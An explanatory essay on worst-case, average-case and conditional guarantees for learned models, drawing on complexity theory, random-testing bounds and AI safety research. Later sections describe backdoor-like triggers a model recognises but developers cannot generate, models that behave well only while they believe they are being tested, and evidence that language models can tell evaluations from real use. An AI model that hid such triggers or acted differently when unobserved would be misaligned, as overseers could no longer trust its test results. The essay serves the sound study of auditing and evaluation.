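# Average-Case and Conditional Guarantees for Learned Algorithms under Computational Limits

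## Worst-case, average-case and conditional guarantees

A guarantee for an algorithm is a well-supported claim about how it behaves on untested inputs. For a program written by a person, the support is usually a proof that follows the program's design. A learned algorithm, such as a trained neural network, has no such design because a training process selects it for its performance on data. Its developers know which data it did well on, but often know little about why. They would still like a guarantee, especially where some errors are serious.

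Worst-case analysis, the traditional and dominant approach in theoretical computer science, summarises an algorithm by its worst performance on any input of a given size, so its guarantees cover every input. The review article *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis* explains that users with a good worst-case guarantee need not work out which inputs matter to them. The article also gives examples of the approach's drawbacks, including the simplex method, a procedure from the 1940s for optimising a linear function under linear constraints. The method routinely solves problems with millions of variables, but in 1972 Klee and Minty constructed problems that force it to run for exponential time. This worst-case result is correct but of almost no use to people who run the method. Such cases motivate weaker guarantees, which cover typical inputs or inputs with some stated property.

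### The three definitions

Suppose a classifier M reads 100 bits describing the state of a pump and outputs either "safe to start" or "not safe". An input x is failing if the state is unsafe but M outputs "safe to start". Let b(x) = 1 if x is failing and b(x) = 0 otherwise. There are 2^100 inputs, about 1.3 × 10^30, so checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

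A **worst-case guarantee** is the claim that a stated set S contains no failing input:

b(x) = 0 for every x in S.

Here S might be all 2^100 strings. An **average-case guarantee** needs a probability distribution D over inputs and a tolerance ε:

Pr[b(x) = 1] ≤ ε, for x drawn from D.

A **conditional guarantee** bounds the same probability given some event A:

Pr[b(x) = 1 | A] ≤ ε, for x drawn from D.

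An average-case guarantee can hold even when the worst-case and conditional guarantees are false. Let D be uniform and let M fail exactly when the first 40 bits are all zero. The failure probability is then 2^-40, a little under one in a trillion, so an average-case guarantee with ε at one in a billion holds. The worst-case guarantee is false because M fails on 2^60 inputs, more than a billion billion. Now suppose the first 20 bits encode the pump's manufacturer, and one manufacturer's code is all zeros. Given that manufacturer, M fails with probability 2^-20, about one in a million, so the conditional guarantee at one in a billion is also false. In general, an average-case bound of ε implies only a bound of ε/Pr(A) on the failure probability within a group A.

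The event A can be passing a test rather than belonging to a group. For example, a second program might inspect each input and raise no alarm. If the test instead examines M itself before deployment, whether A occurs depends on the randomness in training and testing, so the probability must be taken over that randomness as well as over x.

An average-case guarantee covers only its distribution D. In an example from *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis*, each pair of points in a random graph has an even chance of a link, and then all the points in a chosen group are linked to one another. If the group is large enough, the simple method of returning the points with the most links finds it with high probability. If an adversary then deletes links between the group and the rest of the graph, the group stands out more, if anything, but the method fails because the group's members no longer have the most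 links.

Shrinking S is sometimes a better way to weaken a guarantee than averaging. The same article describes a result on caches, small fast memories that hold recently used pages of data. For every deterministic rule for discarding pages, some sequence of requests makes the cache miss every time. But if sequences are limited to those with a stated degree of repetitiveness, discarding the least recently used page keeps the miss rate of a 10,000-page cache at or below 1% on every such sequence, with no assumption about how the sequences are distributed.

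All three definitions assume that b is given, but in practice someone has to supply it. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, defines b(x) = C(M(x)), where M maps an input to an action and C, a "catastrophe detector", outputs 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm. The centre says it does not yet know how to construct a C that has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe and that a useful M would almost never trigger. It also assumes that C takes little enough compute to use in training but too much to run on every output afterwards. If C could be run on every output, one could block the bad outputs and would not need a guarantee about M.

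### Worst over inputs, worst over models

"Worst case" can also mean the worst of the models that training might have produced, as well as the worst input to a given model. Training can produce different models because it is partly random and its result depends on the data, the architecture and the scale.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, uses the phrase in the second way in *My research methodology*. He looks for training methods for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in "egregious misalignment", meaning an AI system that strategically deceives people and resists correction. The worst case here is the worst plausible answer to questions such as what neural networks learn and how they generalise. He uses this high standard for practical reasons. One plausible story of failure is enough to discard a method, which is quicker than finding out how the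 method behaves in practice, and a method that passes might keep working on future systems that nobody can yet describe. He put the chance of finding a method that passes at 25–50%.

Let b_M be the failure function of model M, and let 𝓜 be the set of models that training might plausibly produce. The two choices then combine freely:

| | Every model in 𝓜 | Typical result of training |
|---|---|---|
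| **Every input** | b_M(x) = 0 for all M in 𝓜 and all x | With high probability over M, b_M(x) = 0 for all x |
| **Typical input** | For all M in 𝓜, Pr[b_M(x) = 1] ≤ ε over x | Pr[b_M(x) = 1] ≤ ε over M and x together |

The order of the quantifiers also matters. Suppose each training run yields a pump classifier that fails on exactly one input, chosen uniformly at random from the 2^100 possible inputs. For any input fixed before training, the chance that the trained model fails on it is 2^-100. But the chance of getting a model that is correct on every input is zero.

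The reasons for assuming the worst case differ between inputs and models. Inputs can come from someone who wants M to fail. Evidence about typical inputs doesn't protect against such an attacker, and a small fraction of failing inputs may be as bad as a large one. Models usually come from gradient descent, a non-adversarial training method that adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its errors. Bad models in 𝓜 do no harm if training almost never produces one. The main reason to assume the worst case for models is therefore that we don't know which ones training produces, and evidence about that could justify relaxing the assumption.

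### Producing a good model and certifying a given one

A developer may want a training process that produces a model with few or no failing inputs. An auditor may instead want to certify a finished model. Certifying a model means establishing a guarantee about it with a procedure that has at most some small probability δ of approving the model if the guarantee is false.

Producing a model with no failing inputs can be much easier than auditing one. A pump classifier that always outputs "not safe" has no failing inputs, as its code shows, but it is useless, so the goal is a model that is both useful and free of failures. Even then, the developer can choose an architecture that makes checking easy, or train the model to satisfy the property with a wide margin, while the auditor has to work with whatever model arrives. However, the developer may succeed without knowing it, because a model can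 be free of failing inputs even if no one can prove it.

Adversarial training shows the gap between average-case and worst-case reliability. People or programs search for inputs that make a model fail, and developers then train the model on what they find. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) applied this technique to a system that continues a story by one sentence and must never introduce a new injury. A classifier screened the candidate sentences, and contractors wrote passages meant to fool it. The researchers measured the classifier's failure rate on ordinary text, which directly estimates an average-case quantity. They also measured how hard it was to find failures on purpose, which is only a proxy for a worst-case quantity, since a search that finds nothing may only have been weak. In Filan's interview *Training for Very High Reliability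 with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler called the results somewhat disappointing. The classifier became more robust to the kinds of attack it had trained on, but its failure rate on ordinary text did not measurably change.

An example from the same paper shows this weakness. A hash function scrambles its input into a string of bits that nobody knows how to predict without running the function. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever the hash of its input begins with 80 zeros. About a million of the pump's 2^100 inputs would trigger the misbehavior. Random testing at a billion tries per second would take about 38 million years, on average, to find one. Yet an auditor who spotted the hash condition in the code would know that failing inputs almost certainly exist and how common they are, without having an example. The Alignment Research Center similarly wants to estimate how often a neural network fails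 without having to find an input on which it fails.

### Learning theory and computational hardness

PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, is the standard theoretical account of producing a good model. An unknown rule from a known class (here, the true rule for when a pump is safe) determines the label of each input. The learner sees labelled examples drawn from D and outputs a hypothesis h. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of examples, h must agree with the true rule on at least a 1 − ε fraction of fresh inputs from D. "Probably" allows for an unlucky sample, and "approximately" for rare errors. An efficient PAC learner does this in time polynomial in the input size, 1/ε and 1/δ, for every rule in the class and every D.

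A PAC guarantee is average-case over inputs and worst-case over rules and distributions. It doesn't apply if the inputs after training come from a different distribution than the training examples. The guarantee is a theorem about a learner, proved in advance, and theorists can rarely prove a useful one for large neural networks.

The obstacles to certifying come from another part of the theory. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns a fixed number of input bits into output bits, and its size is the number of gates. Circuits are a convenient common representation because a neural network that computes with finite precision can be converted into a circuit of comparable size, and so can b whenever a program can check for failure.

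P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in time polynomial in the size of the problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. Deciding whether a circuit outputs 1 on some input is in NP, since such an input is the proof. It is also among the hardest problems in NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP. Most computer scientists believe P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

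Worst-case hardness means only that every efficient algorithm fails on some instances, which may be rare or contrived. For example, almost every natural way to formulate the problem of grouping data points into clusters is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP), but *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis* notes that simple methods cluster real data well.

Cryptography needs problems that are hard on typical instances, since a code that resists attack on only a few contrived messages protects nobody. The basic object is the one-way function, which is easy to compute but which any efficient algorithm has only a negligible probability of inverting on typical outputs. Multiplying two large random primes is the familiar candidate, because the product is quick to compute but no one knows an efficient way to recover the primes on an ordinary computer. If one-way functions exist, then P differs from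 NP, but whether the converse holds is an open question.

Obfuscation, a stronger tool, rewrites a program so that it computes the same outputs, but an efficient reader can learn nothing useful from its code beyond its input-output behaviour. Cryptographers have shown that the most demanding version is impossible for some programs, and they work with weaker ones. One of these requires that if two programs have the same length and behaviour, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated forms apart. Obfuscation matters for certifying because the auditor in the hash example succeeded by reading the code, and obfuscation is a way of making code unreadable.

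### When an average is enough

Whether an average-case guarantee is enough depends on how much harm a single failure can do. Ziegler and colleagues call a setting low-stakes if no single action is catastrophic, so the goal is good average performance. They call it high-stakes if catastrophic outcomes are possible and the system must avoid worst-case failures. In the interview with Filan, Ziegler credits this distinction to Christiano.

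Christiano's formal version covers a system that makes T decisions in a row. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can matter, and let k be the number of decisions made before new data reach the model through retraining. The goal is a total value within the order of ρk√T of what a well-behaved model would have achieved. The average shortfall per decision is then about ρk/√T, which shrinks as the system runs. With ρ = 1 and k = 100, it is about 0.1 after a million decisions and 0.001 after ten billion. The model does badly for a while after the distribution of inputs changes, but this is tolerable because its operators retrain it on the new inputs and the losses in between are small by assumption. Theorists can prove such bounds when the training objective is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima). For neural networks, Christiano only argues that something similar should hold.

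The pump fits this description if a wrong "safe to start" wears out a cheap seal, but if the error floods a town, ρ is enormous and the bound is vacuous. The classifier that fails once in a trillion uniform inputs has about a 60% chance of failing at least once in a trillion uses. Low-stakes systems can also cause harm. Christiano worries that a situation could deteriorate through thousands of small steps, none of which people understand well enough to correct, and good average performance does not prevent harm if the training signal rewards the wrong thing.

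When the stakes are high, Christiano proposes combining a guarantee of good average performance with a worst-case bound on catastrophic behaviour alone. Together these require less than perfection, as the pump example shows. Refusing to start a safe pump is a nuisance, so an average-case guarantee is enough. Starting an unsafe pump must never happen, and a cautious model can ensure this by refusing every doubtful case. The average-case guarantee rules out a useless model that always refuses. Christiano hopes that a capable model can keep such a wide safety margin with little loss of performance.

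Critics doubt that an average-case guarantee and a worst-case bound together give people what they want. The average is taken over decisions scored one at a time, but their value often depends on how they combine. One wrong character can ruin a computer program, for example, and a second then does no further damage. Many small errors in the same direction may also add up to a disaster that none would cause alone. And if an AI system's task is itself high-stakes, such as helping to prevent a war, avoiding catastrophe is hard to separate from doing the job well. Christiano replied that whoever scores the decisions can take their combined effects into account, and that the worst-case bound is meant only to keep any single decision from mattering so much that an average cannot control it. Systems must still be made to meet that bound, and in 2018 he named the difficulty of securing worst-case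 performance as one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with present methods might be impossible.

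## Why the argument against worst-case guarantees also reaches weaker ones

The usual argument against worst-case guarantees for learned algorithms starts with a circuit b that outputs 1 on the inputs where a model fails. Deciding whether b ever outputs 1 is NP-hard, so if P differs from NP, no efficient procedure can correctly tell, for every model, whether it has a failing input. A weaker guarantee requires only a small failure probability, either on average or given some condition. This works if the tolerance is moderate and the inputs keep coming from the tested distribution. But people usually want a guarantee to cover rare and important events, to survive a change in the inputs, or to hold under any distribution that might arise. These demands bring the weaker guarantee closer to a worst-case one, and some make it equivalent.

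### Rare events and changed distributions

Let A be an event of probability p. As in the manufacturer example, an average-case guarantee with tolerance ε gives only a bound of ε/p within A, because the failures inside A can't have more probability than all the failures together:

Pr[b(x) = 1 | A] = Pr[b(x) = 1 and A] / p ≤ ε/p.

The average alone does not imply a tighter bound than this. If p is at least ε, all of the model's failures could lie inside A, with total probability ε, so its failure probability given A would be exactly ε/p. If p is at most ε, the model could fail on every input in A.

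Suppose the last 20 bits of the pump's input are all ones exactly when the casing has cracked, and that a cracked pump is always unsafe to start. Under the uniform distribution, this happens with probability 2^-20, slightly less than one in a million. A classifier that outputs "safe to start" for every cracked pump, and is right about everything else, therefore satisfies an average-case guarantee with ε = 10^-6. So the guarantee does not limit how often the classifier is wrong about cracked pumps. Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 1% among them would require an ε of about 10^-8, and the number of random tests needed to support a guarantee grows in proportion to 1/ε.

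A similar bound covers a change of distribution. Let D be the old distribution and D′ the new one, and suppose that D′ gives no input more than c times its probability under D. Adding up the probabilities of the failing inputs gives

Pr[b(x) = 1 under D′] ≤ c · Pr[b(x) = 1 under D] ≤ cε.

Conditioning on A is the special case c = 1/p, since it multiplies the probability of each input in A by 1/p and sets the probability of every other input to 0.

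The constant c can be enormous even if the change looks mild. Suppose each of the 100 bits is independently 1 with probability 0.5 under D and 0.6 under D′. The all-ones input is then 1.2^100 times as likely under D′, so c is about 83 million. The bound overstates the increase in failure rate for most sets of failing inputs, but the increase can still be large. A model that fails exactly when 80 or more bits are 1 has a failure rate of about 6 × 10^-10 under D and about 1.6 × 10^-5 under D′, roughly 30,000 times higher.

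The same inequality is the basis of the theory of average-case hardness. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, explain that an efficient translation from one problem to another preserves good average performance if it produces each input of the second problem with probability at most a polynomial factor above that input's probability under the problem's own distribution. Theorists can accept this factor because their algorithms often take the tolerance as a parameter, so running one with tolerance ε/c achieves tolerance ε after the translation. A trained network has no such parameter. Training fixes its failure rate, so the bound on that rate grows by the factor c.

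### Every distribution at once

An average-case guarantee that holds under every input distribution, which one might ask for when the distribution is unknown, is a worst-case guarantee. A distribution can put all its probability on any single input x, and the failure probability is then b(x), which is either 0 or 1. If the guarantee bounds this probability by some ε below 1, b(x) must be 0 for every x.

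Lowering ε under one fixed distribution also eventually leads to a worst-case guarantee. In *Hardness Amplification for Errorless Heuristics*, Bogdanov and Safra (2007) describe a range of standards for solving a problem on "most" inputs, from 1% of them through 99% to all but a tiny fraction, and note that pushing this too far leads back to the worst case. For uniform 100-bit inputs, this happens once ε is below 2^-100, the probability of a single input.

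One can also weaken the demand by letting the model depend on the distribution. For each D, let some model in a finite set 𝓜 have a failure probability of at most ε. Each model may do terribly on the distributions meant for the others, so this seems much weaker than a worst-case guarantee. Yao's minimax principle shows that it is closer than it looks. Andrew Yao derived the principle in 1977 from von Neumann's theorem on two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Here one player picks a model, the other picks an input, and the second player wins if the model fails. A randomised algorithm R is a probability distribution over 𝓜, and the principle is the equation

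min over R of max over x of Pr[b_M(x) = 1, M from R] = max over D of min over M of Pr[b_M(x) = 1, x from D].

If the right-hand side is at most ε, there is one fixed way of picking a model at random that fails with probability at most ε on each input, provided that nobody chooses the input after seeing which model was picked.

A majority vote can then remove the randomness. Suppose any wrong yes-or-no answer counts as a failure, ε is 0.1, and we draw 220 models independently from R. The chance that at least half of them are wrong on a given input is below 2^-100. There are 2^100 inputs, so the chance that this happens on at least one of them is below 1, and some group of 220 models must therefore give the right majority answer on every input. The argument proves that such a group exists but gives no efficient way to find it. Theorists mostly use Yao's principle in the other direction. They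 exhibit one input distribution on which every deterministic algorithm does badly, and conclude that every randomised algorithm does at least as badly on some input.

Many of these distributions would never occur in practice, so it seems fair to exclude some. The usual restriction is to efficiently samplable distributions, which an efficient program can generate from random bits. Bogdanov and Trevisan mention an argument that any distribution found "in nature" should be of this kind. But a program that prints one stored 100-bit string is also an efficient sampler, and that string could be an input on which the algorithm fails. The restriction helps only if the sampler can't have a failing input written into it, for example because one sampler must work for infinitely many input lengths, or because its code is too short.

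### Weighting inputs by their description length

Limiting the length of the sampler's code leads to a distribution that favours inputs with short descriptions. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x, in a fixed programming language where no complete program is the beginning of another. The universal distribution gives x the weight m(x) = 2^-K(x). A string of a million zeros gets a high weight because a short loop prints it. The result of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, so its weight is around 2^-1,000,000.

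For every distribution P that a program can compute, or approximate from below, there is a constant c such that P(x) ≤ c · m(x) for all x, where m is the universal distribution. So a guarantee with tolerance ε under m becomes one with tolerance cε under P. The constant is exponential in the length of the shortest program for P, so it is small only for distributions that are simple to describe.

Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, proved that any algorithm that always halts has an average running time under m of the same order as its worst-case running time. Let T(n) be the longest time the algorithm takes on any input of length n. Let P be the distribution that moves all the weight m gives to inputs of length n onto the alphabetically first one that takes time T(n). A program can find this input by trying every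 input of that length, so the domination bound applies to P. Hence m gives this input at least 1/c of all the weight at length n, and the average running time is between T(n)/c and T(n).

Li and Vitanyi's example is Quicksort, a standard sorting method. It takes time of order n log n on average over random lists of n items, but simple versions take order n² on lists that are already sorted or nearly sorted. Those lists are easy to describe, so m gives them high weight, and the average time under m is also of order n². They add that lists in practice are often nearly sorted, which is a reason to take the slow average more seriously than the fast one.

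The proof also applies to failures. If M fails on some input of length n, a program containing M and the check b can search for the first such input and print it. That input therefore has a description not much longer than M, b and n together. Bogdanov and Trevisan give the theorem for a fixed algorithm and growing inputs. If the algorithm's error rate under m, among inputs of length n, is at most 1/n³, then it errs on only finitely many inputs. The first error at length n has a description of about log n + 2 log log n bits plus a constant. But any input with low enough probability under m to satisfy the 1/n³ bound needs almost 2 log n bits, which contradicts the shorter description when n is large.

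For a learned algorithm, the constant is too large for most of this to be useful. A pump classifier with a million 16-bit weights takes 16 million bits to write down, so "the first failing input of this classifier" is a far longer description than the 100 bits of the input itself. A simpler bound still holds. If the failure probability under m is at most ε, then every failing input x has 2^-K(x) ≤ ε, so K(x) is at least log₂(1/ε). With ε = 10^-6, this rules out failing inputs with descriptions shorter than 20 bits, which is less than three characters of text. The guarantee would therefore exclude failures on very regular inputs, but it would still allow a failure on a string that looks like a random password, because that string's weight would be about 2^-100 or slightly less.

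No program can compute K, so nobody can test a model under m. Antunes and Fortnow (2005), in *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions*, study a version of m that counts only programs that print x within a polynomial time limit. One can sample from a distribution that dominates this version, up to a polynomial factor, by writing a random program, running it up to the limit and keeping whatever it prints. Under a strong assumption about the size of circuits needed for certain exponential-time problems, they show that the time-limited distribution dominates every efficiently samplable one, up to a polynomial factor that depends on the sampler.

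Under the same assumption, they also show that an algorithm with polynomial average running time under every samplable distribution must run in polynomial time on each input x, unless x has a short description and computing x from that description takes a long time. "The first failing input of M" can be such a description if M is small and nobody has a better way to find the input than exhaustive search.

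### Counting failing inputs

Even when the input distribution is fixed and uniform, the guarantee must still be established. Let q be the fraction of inputs on which the circuit b outputs 1. About 26,500 random inputs are enough to estimate q to within 0.01 with 99% confidence, however large the circuit is. But distinguishing q = 0 from a tiny positive q is NP-hard, because it means deciding whether b ever outputs 1. Estimating q to within any fixed factor is at least as hard, because such an estimate is zero exactly when q is zero.

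Computing q exactly is even harder, as far as anyone knows. It amounts to counting the failing inputs, and counting the inputs on which a circuit outputs 1 is complete for #P, the class of counting problems that Valiant defined in 1979. An efficient algorithm for this kind of counting would give an efficient way to count the solutions of any NP problem.

Approximate counting is much closer to NP. Larry Stockmeyer's 1983 work leads to a randomised algorithm that estimates q to within a factor of 1 + η, in time polynomial in the circuit's size and 1/η. The algorithm uses an NP oracle, a hypothetical subroutine that answers any NP question in one step. It first chooses a random subset of the 100 bits and tosses a coin to decide whether to keep the inputs whose bits in that subset have an even sum or those with an odd sum. This keeps each input with probability one half. The algorithm adds more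 such constraints, and after each one it asks the oracle whether any failing input is left. The classifier that fails whenever the first 40 input bits are zero has 2^60 failing inputs, which will probably run out after about 60 constraints. The number of constraints therefore gives an estimate of the count to within a constant factor. To sharpen the estimate, the algorithm applies the same method to lists of 20 failing inputs. The number of such lists is the 20th power of the original count, so taking the 20th root reduces an error of a factor of 8 to one of 8^(1/20), about 1.11.

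Nearly all the difficulty of estimating a failure rate lies in deciding whether any failing input exists. An auditor who could always decide this could also estimate any failure rate, however small, to within a few percent. Conversely, an auditor who can estimate arbitrarily small failure rates to within any fixed factor can decide whether a failing input exists.

Even a crude additive estimate of a conditional failure probability can be hard to compute. Let φ be a formula on 99 bits, and add one more bit y. Let A contain the all-zeros input and every input with y = 1 whose other bits satisfy φ, and let b output y. Checking whether an input is in A is easy. If no assignment satisfies φ, then A contains only the all-zeros input and the failure probability given A is 0. If s ≥ 1 assignments satisfy φ, the probability is s/(s + 1), which is at least one half. An estimate within 0.2 of the true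 value would therefore determine whether φ is satisfiable, and the same construction works for formulas of any length. Sampling doesn't help, because one would first have to find members of A.

A program can also easily achieve low average error while doing little to solve the problem. Bogdanov and Safra discuss random formulas with n variables and 50n clauses, each a condition on three variables. Almost all of these formulas are unsatisfiable, so a program that always answers "unsatisfiable" is almost always right. An errorless heuristic must either give the right answer or output "I don't know". To give the right answer on most of these formulas, it would have to certify that they are unsatisfiable, which nobody knows how to do efficiently.

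These results also apply to neural networks. In many networks each unit computes ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For bits x and y, NOT x is 1 − x, x AND y is ReLU(x + y − 1), and x OR y is 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), so a ReLU network of proportional size can copy any circuit. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, even though their inputs are real numbers.

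### From detecting failures to finding them

An auditor who can tell whether any failing inputs exist can also find one. Suppose a detector takes a prefix, meaning the first few bits of an input, and reports whether any failing input begins with it. The auditor first asks about the empty prefix. If the answer is no, M has no failing input. If it is yes, the auditor asks about inputs that begin with 0. If the answer is yes again, the search continues among those inputs. If it is no, some failing input must begin with 1, and the search continues there. Each later question halves the set of remaining inputs in the same way, so the auditor can find a complete failing input among 2^100 candidates with 101 questions.

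A conditional guarantee for every prefix, with any tolerance below 1, is therefore a worst-case guarantee, simply because the longest prefixes are single inputs. With bisection, an auditor can find the failure by learning whether the failure rate is exactly zero after each of about 100 well-chosen prefixes. An estimate of the rate is not enough. The auditor can easily get one to within 0.01 for any prefix by fixing the prefix and drawing the other bits at random. But if M fails on only one input, these estimates will all be about zero until the prefix matches all but the last few bits of that input, and the auditor has no way to find such a prefix.

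In *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case*, Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007) use a search of this kind to build samplers that don't need a failing input built in. If P differs from NP, any efficient algorithm B that tries to decide whether formulas are satisfiable must make mistakes. They prove that some efficiently samplable distribution then makes B err more than one time in six, at infinitely many input lengths. The sampler uses B itself to find the hard formulas.

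The argument starts by turning B into a search procedure S. Given a formula that B classifies as satisfiable, S sets the first variable to 0 and then to 1, and runs B on both shorter formulas. If B accepts one of them, S continues with that one. If B rejects both, at least one of its three answers is wrong. So S ends with a satisfying assignment, three formulas on which B's answers are inconsistent, or an initial "no" from B.

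The sampler then writes a formula φ meaning "some satisfiable formula of length n defeats S". This is true for infinitely many n, since otherwise S would solve the problem. The sampler runs S on φ. If the run ends in a contradictory triple, the triple contains an error by B. If B rejects φ, B is wrong because φ is true. If S finds a satisfying assignment for φ, the assignment describes a satisfiable formula that defeats S, so running S on that formula must end in a contradictory triple or a wrong "no". In every case the sampler has at most three formulas, and B is wrong about at least one. Vereshchagin's *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper* raised the error probability to just under one third for randomised algorithms, assuming that they can't solve all NP problems either.

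Gutfreund and colleagues conclude that good heuristics for NP-hard problems will always be tied to particular distributions. But the argument depends on B being an algorithm for satisfiability. The sampler can express the search for an input where B fails as a satisfiability problem, which B is designed to solve. A pump classifier isn't designed to solve such problems, so it can't be used in this way to find its own failing inputs.

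### Inputs that are easy to recognise and hard to generate

Christiano's main worry about adversarial training is that a model may fail on inputs that it can easily recognise but its developers can't generate. If the developers could generate these inputs, they would train the model on them and the failure would probably disappear. If the model couldn't recognise them, it couldn't consistently treat them differently from other inputs. So the failures that survive careful training may well be of this kind. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes the result as a model that performs well on the training distribution but still behaves unacceptably on some input in deployment.

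Suppose a model that reads text misbehaves whenever the text contains the two prime factors of a certain 2,048-bit number. The model can recognise such a text by multiplying, but to write one, its developers would have to factor the number, which they can't do if factoring is as hard as most cryptographers believe. Any distribution they can sample efficiently must then give these texts a negligible probability, since otherwise they could factor the number by drawing samples and checking them. Their average-case guarantee is therefore true, with an extremely small ε. But whoever picked the two primes can type them in at any time, and the inputs then come from a distribution for which c is so large that the bound cε is useless. A guarantee conditional on the text containing the factors would cover this failure, but the developers couldn't test it, for the same reason that sampling from A failed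 above.

A trigger might also be something non-cryptographic, such as convincing evidence that the model is in real use or a situation that nobody foresaw. Christiano expects the world to produce kinds of failure that developers can't find, because it is much more complex than any training process.

The Alignment Research Center sees some use for average-case estimates here. It suggests treating a red team, the people or programs that search for failures, as a distribution over inputs, and estimating how likely the team is to find an input that causes a failure, even if it never has. A model that behaves well only because it believes it is in training will sometimes mistake a fake situation for a real one. Its failure rate on the red team's inputs may be tiny, but the centre expects it to be much higher than that of a harmless model, which is very unlikely to cause a complicated catastrophe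 by accident. A rough estimate could therefore tell the two apart, provided it is accurate to within some factor and not just to within a fixed amount.

This is more promising for vague triggers than for exact ones. The model may respond to a good imitation of a real situation as if it were real, but it won't respond to the wrong prime factors, so the red team can succeed only by guessing the right ones.

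### Where the argument stops

NP-hardness concerns the worst model, so the circuits that defeat an efficient auditor may be ones that no training process would ever produce. The theorem of Gutfreund and colleagues goes somewhat further if the auditor takes the role of B. An auditor that looks for failing inputs is trying to decide satisfiability, so for every efficient auditor there is an efficient process that keeps producing circuits the auditor misjudges. But that process works from the auditor's own code and needs more time than the auditor does, which makes it very different from gradient descent on pump data.

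Training could drift in that direction if developers used the auditor's verdicts to decide which models to keep. Christiano has warned that repeatedly selecting models with the same inspection tools might remove only the failures those tools can reveal.

A claim that auditors will fail on typical trained models needs stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP. At a minimum, some efficiently samplable distribution of circuits must be hard for every efficient auditor. A one-way function f would provide one. For a random x, it is easy to build a circuit that outputs 1 on exactly the inputs that f maps to f(x), but finding such an input means inverting f. Theorists also know how to turn this search problem into a yes-or-no problem that is hard on average. However, Bogdanov and Trevisan's survey covers results showing that some standard kinds of proof can't derive one-way functions from P ≠ NP.

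Even then, the hard circuits would be ones that somebody built to be hard. Cryptographers can deliberately hide a failure in a model, but complexity theory doesn't establish whether ordinary training produces models anything like this.

Christiano gives one reason to think it might not. Training improves a network only through its performance on the training data, so a part that never does anything on those data cannot become capable. A failure that takes real competence must therefore use parts that also run on training inputs, where an auditor could observe them. He calls the argument subtle and easy to get wrong. It doesn't cover failures that need no competence, such as an erratic answer to an unfamiliar input, and in the cracked-pump example one wrong "safe to start" is enough.

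Some evidence also suggests that actual networks can be easier to verify than the worst case. Katz and colleagues, who proved the NP-completeness result, published it together with a solver that verified properties of real aircraft collision avoidance networks, each with 300 ReLU units. Those networks are tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about models with billions of weights. But the solver finished on these instances even though the general problem is NP-hard.

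## Testing on random inputs

The most direct way to get an average-case guarantee is to draw inputs from D, run the model on each and count the failures. The tester doesn't need to read the model's code, so the method works even if the code is obfuscated. The number of tests required doesn't depend on the size of the model or the number of possible inputs. However, n tests can't support a bound on the failure rate much below 1/n.

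### No failures in n tests

Suppose the model fails with probability p on an input drawn from D, and the tester draws n inputs independently. The chance that it fails on none of them is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(-pn). If p is at least 3/n, that chance is at most e^-3, or about 5%. So a tester who approves a model only after n tests without a failure will approve one this bad at most 5% of the time. This is the rule of three, which says that if n independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence.

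The 5% is the δ in the definition of certifying. The chance that an approved model is bad is a different number, because it also depends on which models are tested. Suppose 99 of every 100 candidates have a failure rate of 3/n and the other one never fails. About five of the bad models will pass, as will the good one, so about five in six approved models will be bad.

For any other δ, the bound is ln(1/δ)/n. It is 4.6/n at 99% confidence and 13.8/n if the tester accepts a one-in-a-million chance of a wrong approval. For the same tolerance, that extra confidence takes only three times as many tests, but a tolerance 100 times smaller takes 100 times as many. The bound is looser if some tests fail. At 95% confidence, it is about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two.

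Three million tests without a failure give a bound of 10^-6 on the failure rate. A model with that failure rate would still fail a thousand times, on average, in a billion uses. Lowering the bound to an average of one failure in a billion uses would take three billion tests without a failure, or three tests for every use.

A promise of no failures at all covers even fewer uses. Suppose n tests and the next m uses all come from the same distribution. If exactly one of these n + m inputs fails, it falls among the uses with probability m/(n + m). If several fail, the chance that all of them fall there is lower. So the probability of n clean tests followed by at least one failure in m uses is at most m/(n + m). For three million tests, this bound reaches 5% at about 158,000 uses. An exact calculation for independent draws raises that to about 437,000 uses, still less than a sixth of the number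 of tests.

However many random tests an algorithm passes, the upper bound on its failure rate stays above zero. Distinguishing a failure rate of zero from a tiny one is NP-hard, even for an auditor who can read the code.

### What the rule assumes

The tests must be independent draws. A log with one reading per second from a single pump may contain three million readings but only a few different situations. The choice of model must also not depend on the tests. If a developer tries 20 models that each have a failure rate of 3/n and keeps any that passes, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Allowing for 20 candidates doubles the bound to about 6/n, since ln(20/0.05) is about 6. If the developer trains on the test inputs, passing the tests gives no bound on the failure rate.

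The inputs in use must also come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Three million uniformly drawn pump inputs include, on average, about three that describe a cracked casing, so the classifier that calls every cracked pump safe has about a 6% chance of passing all the tests. If it is then used at a site with old pumps, where one in a hundred is cracked, it will fail on one input in a hundred.

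If a model can tell tests from real use and acts on the difference, passing every test puts no limit on how often it fails in use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models to classify transcripts as tests or real use. Given one transcript of each kind, a model ranked the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models may not act on this ability, though. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests.

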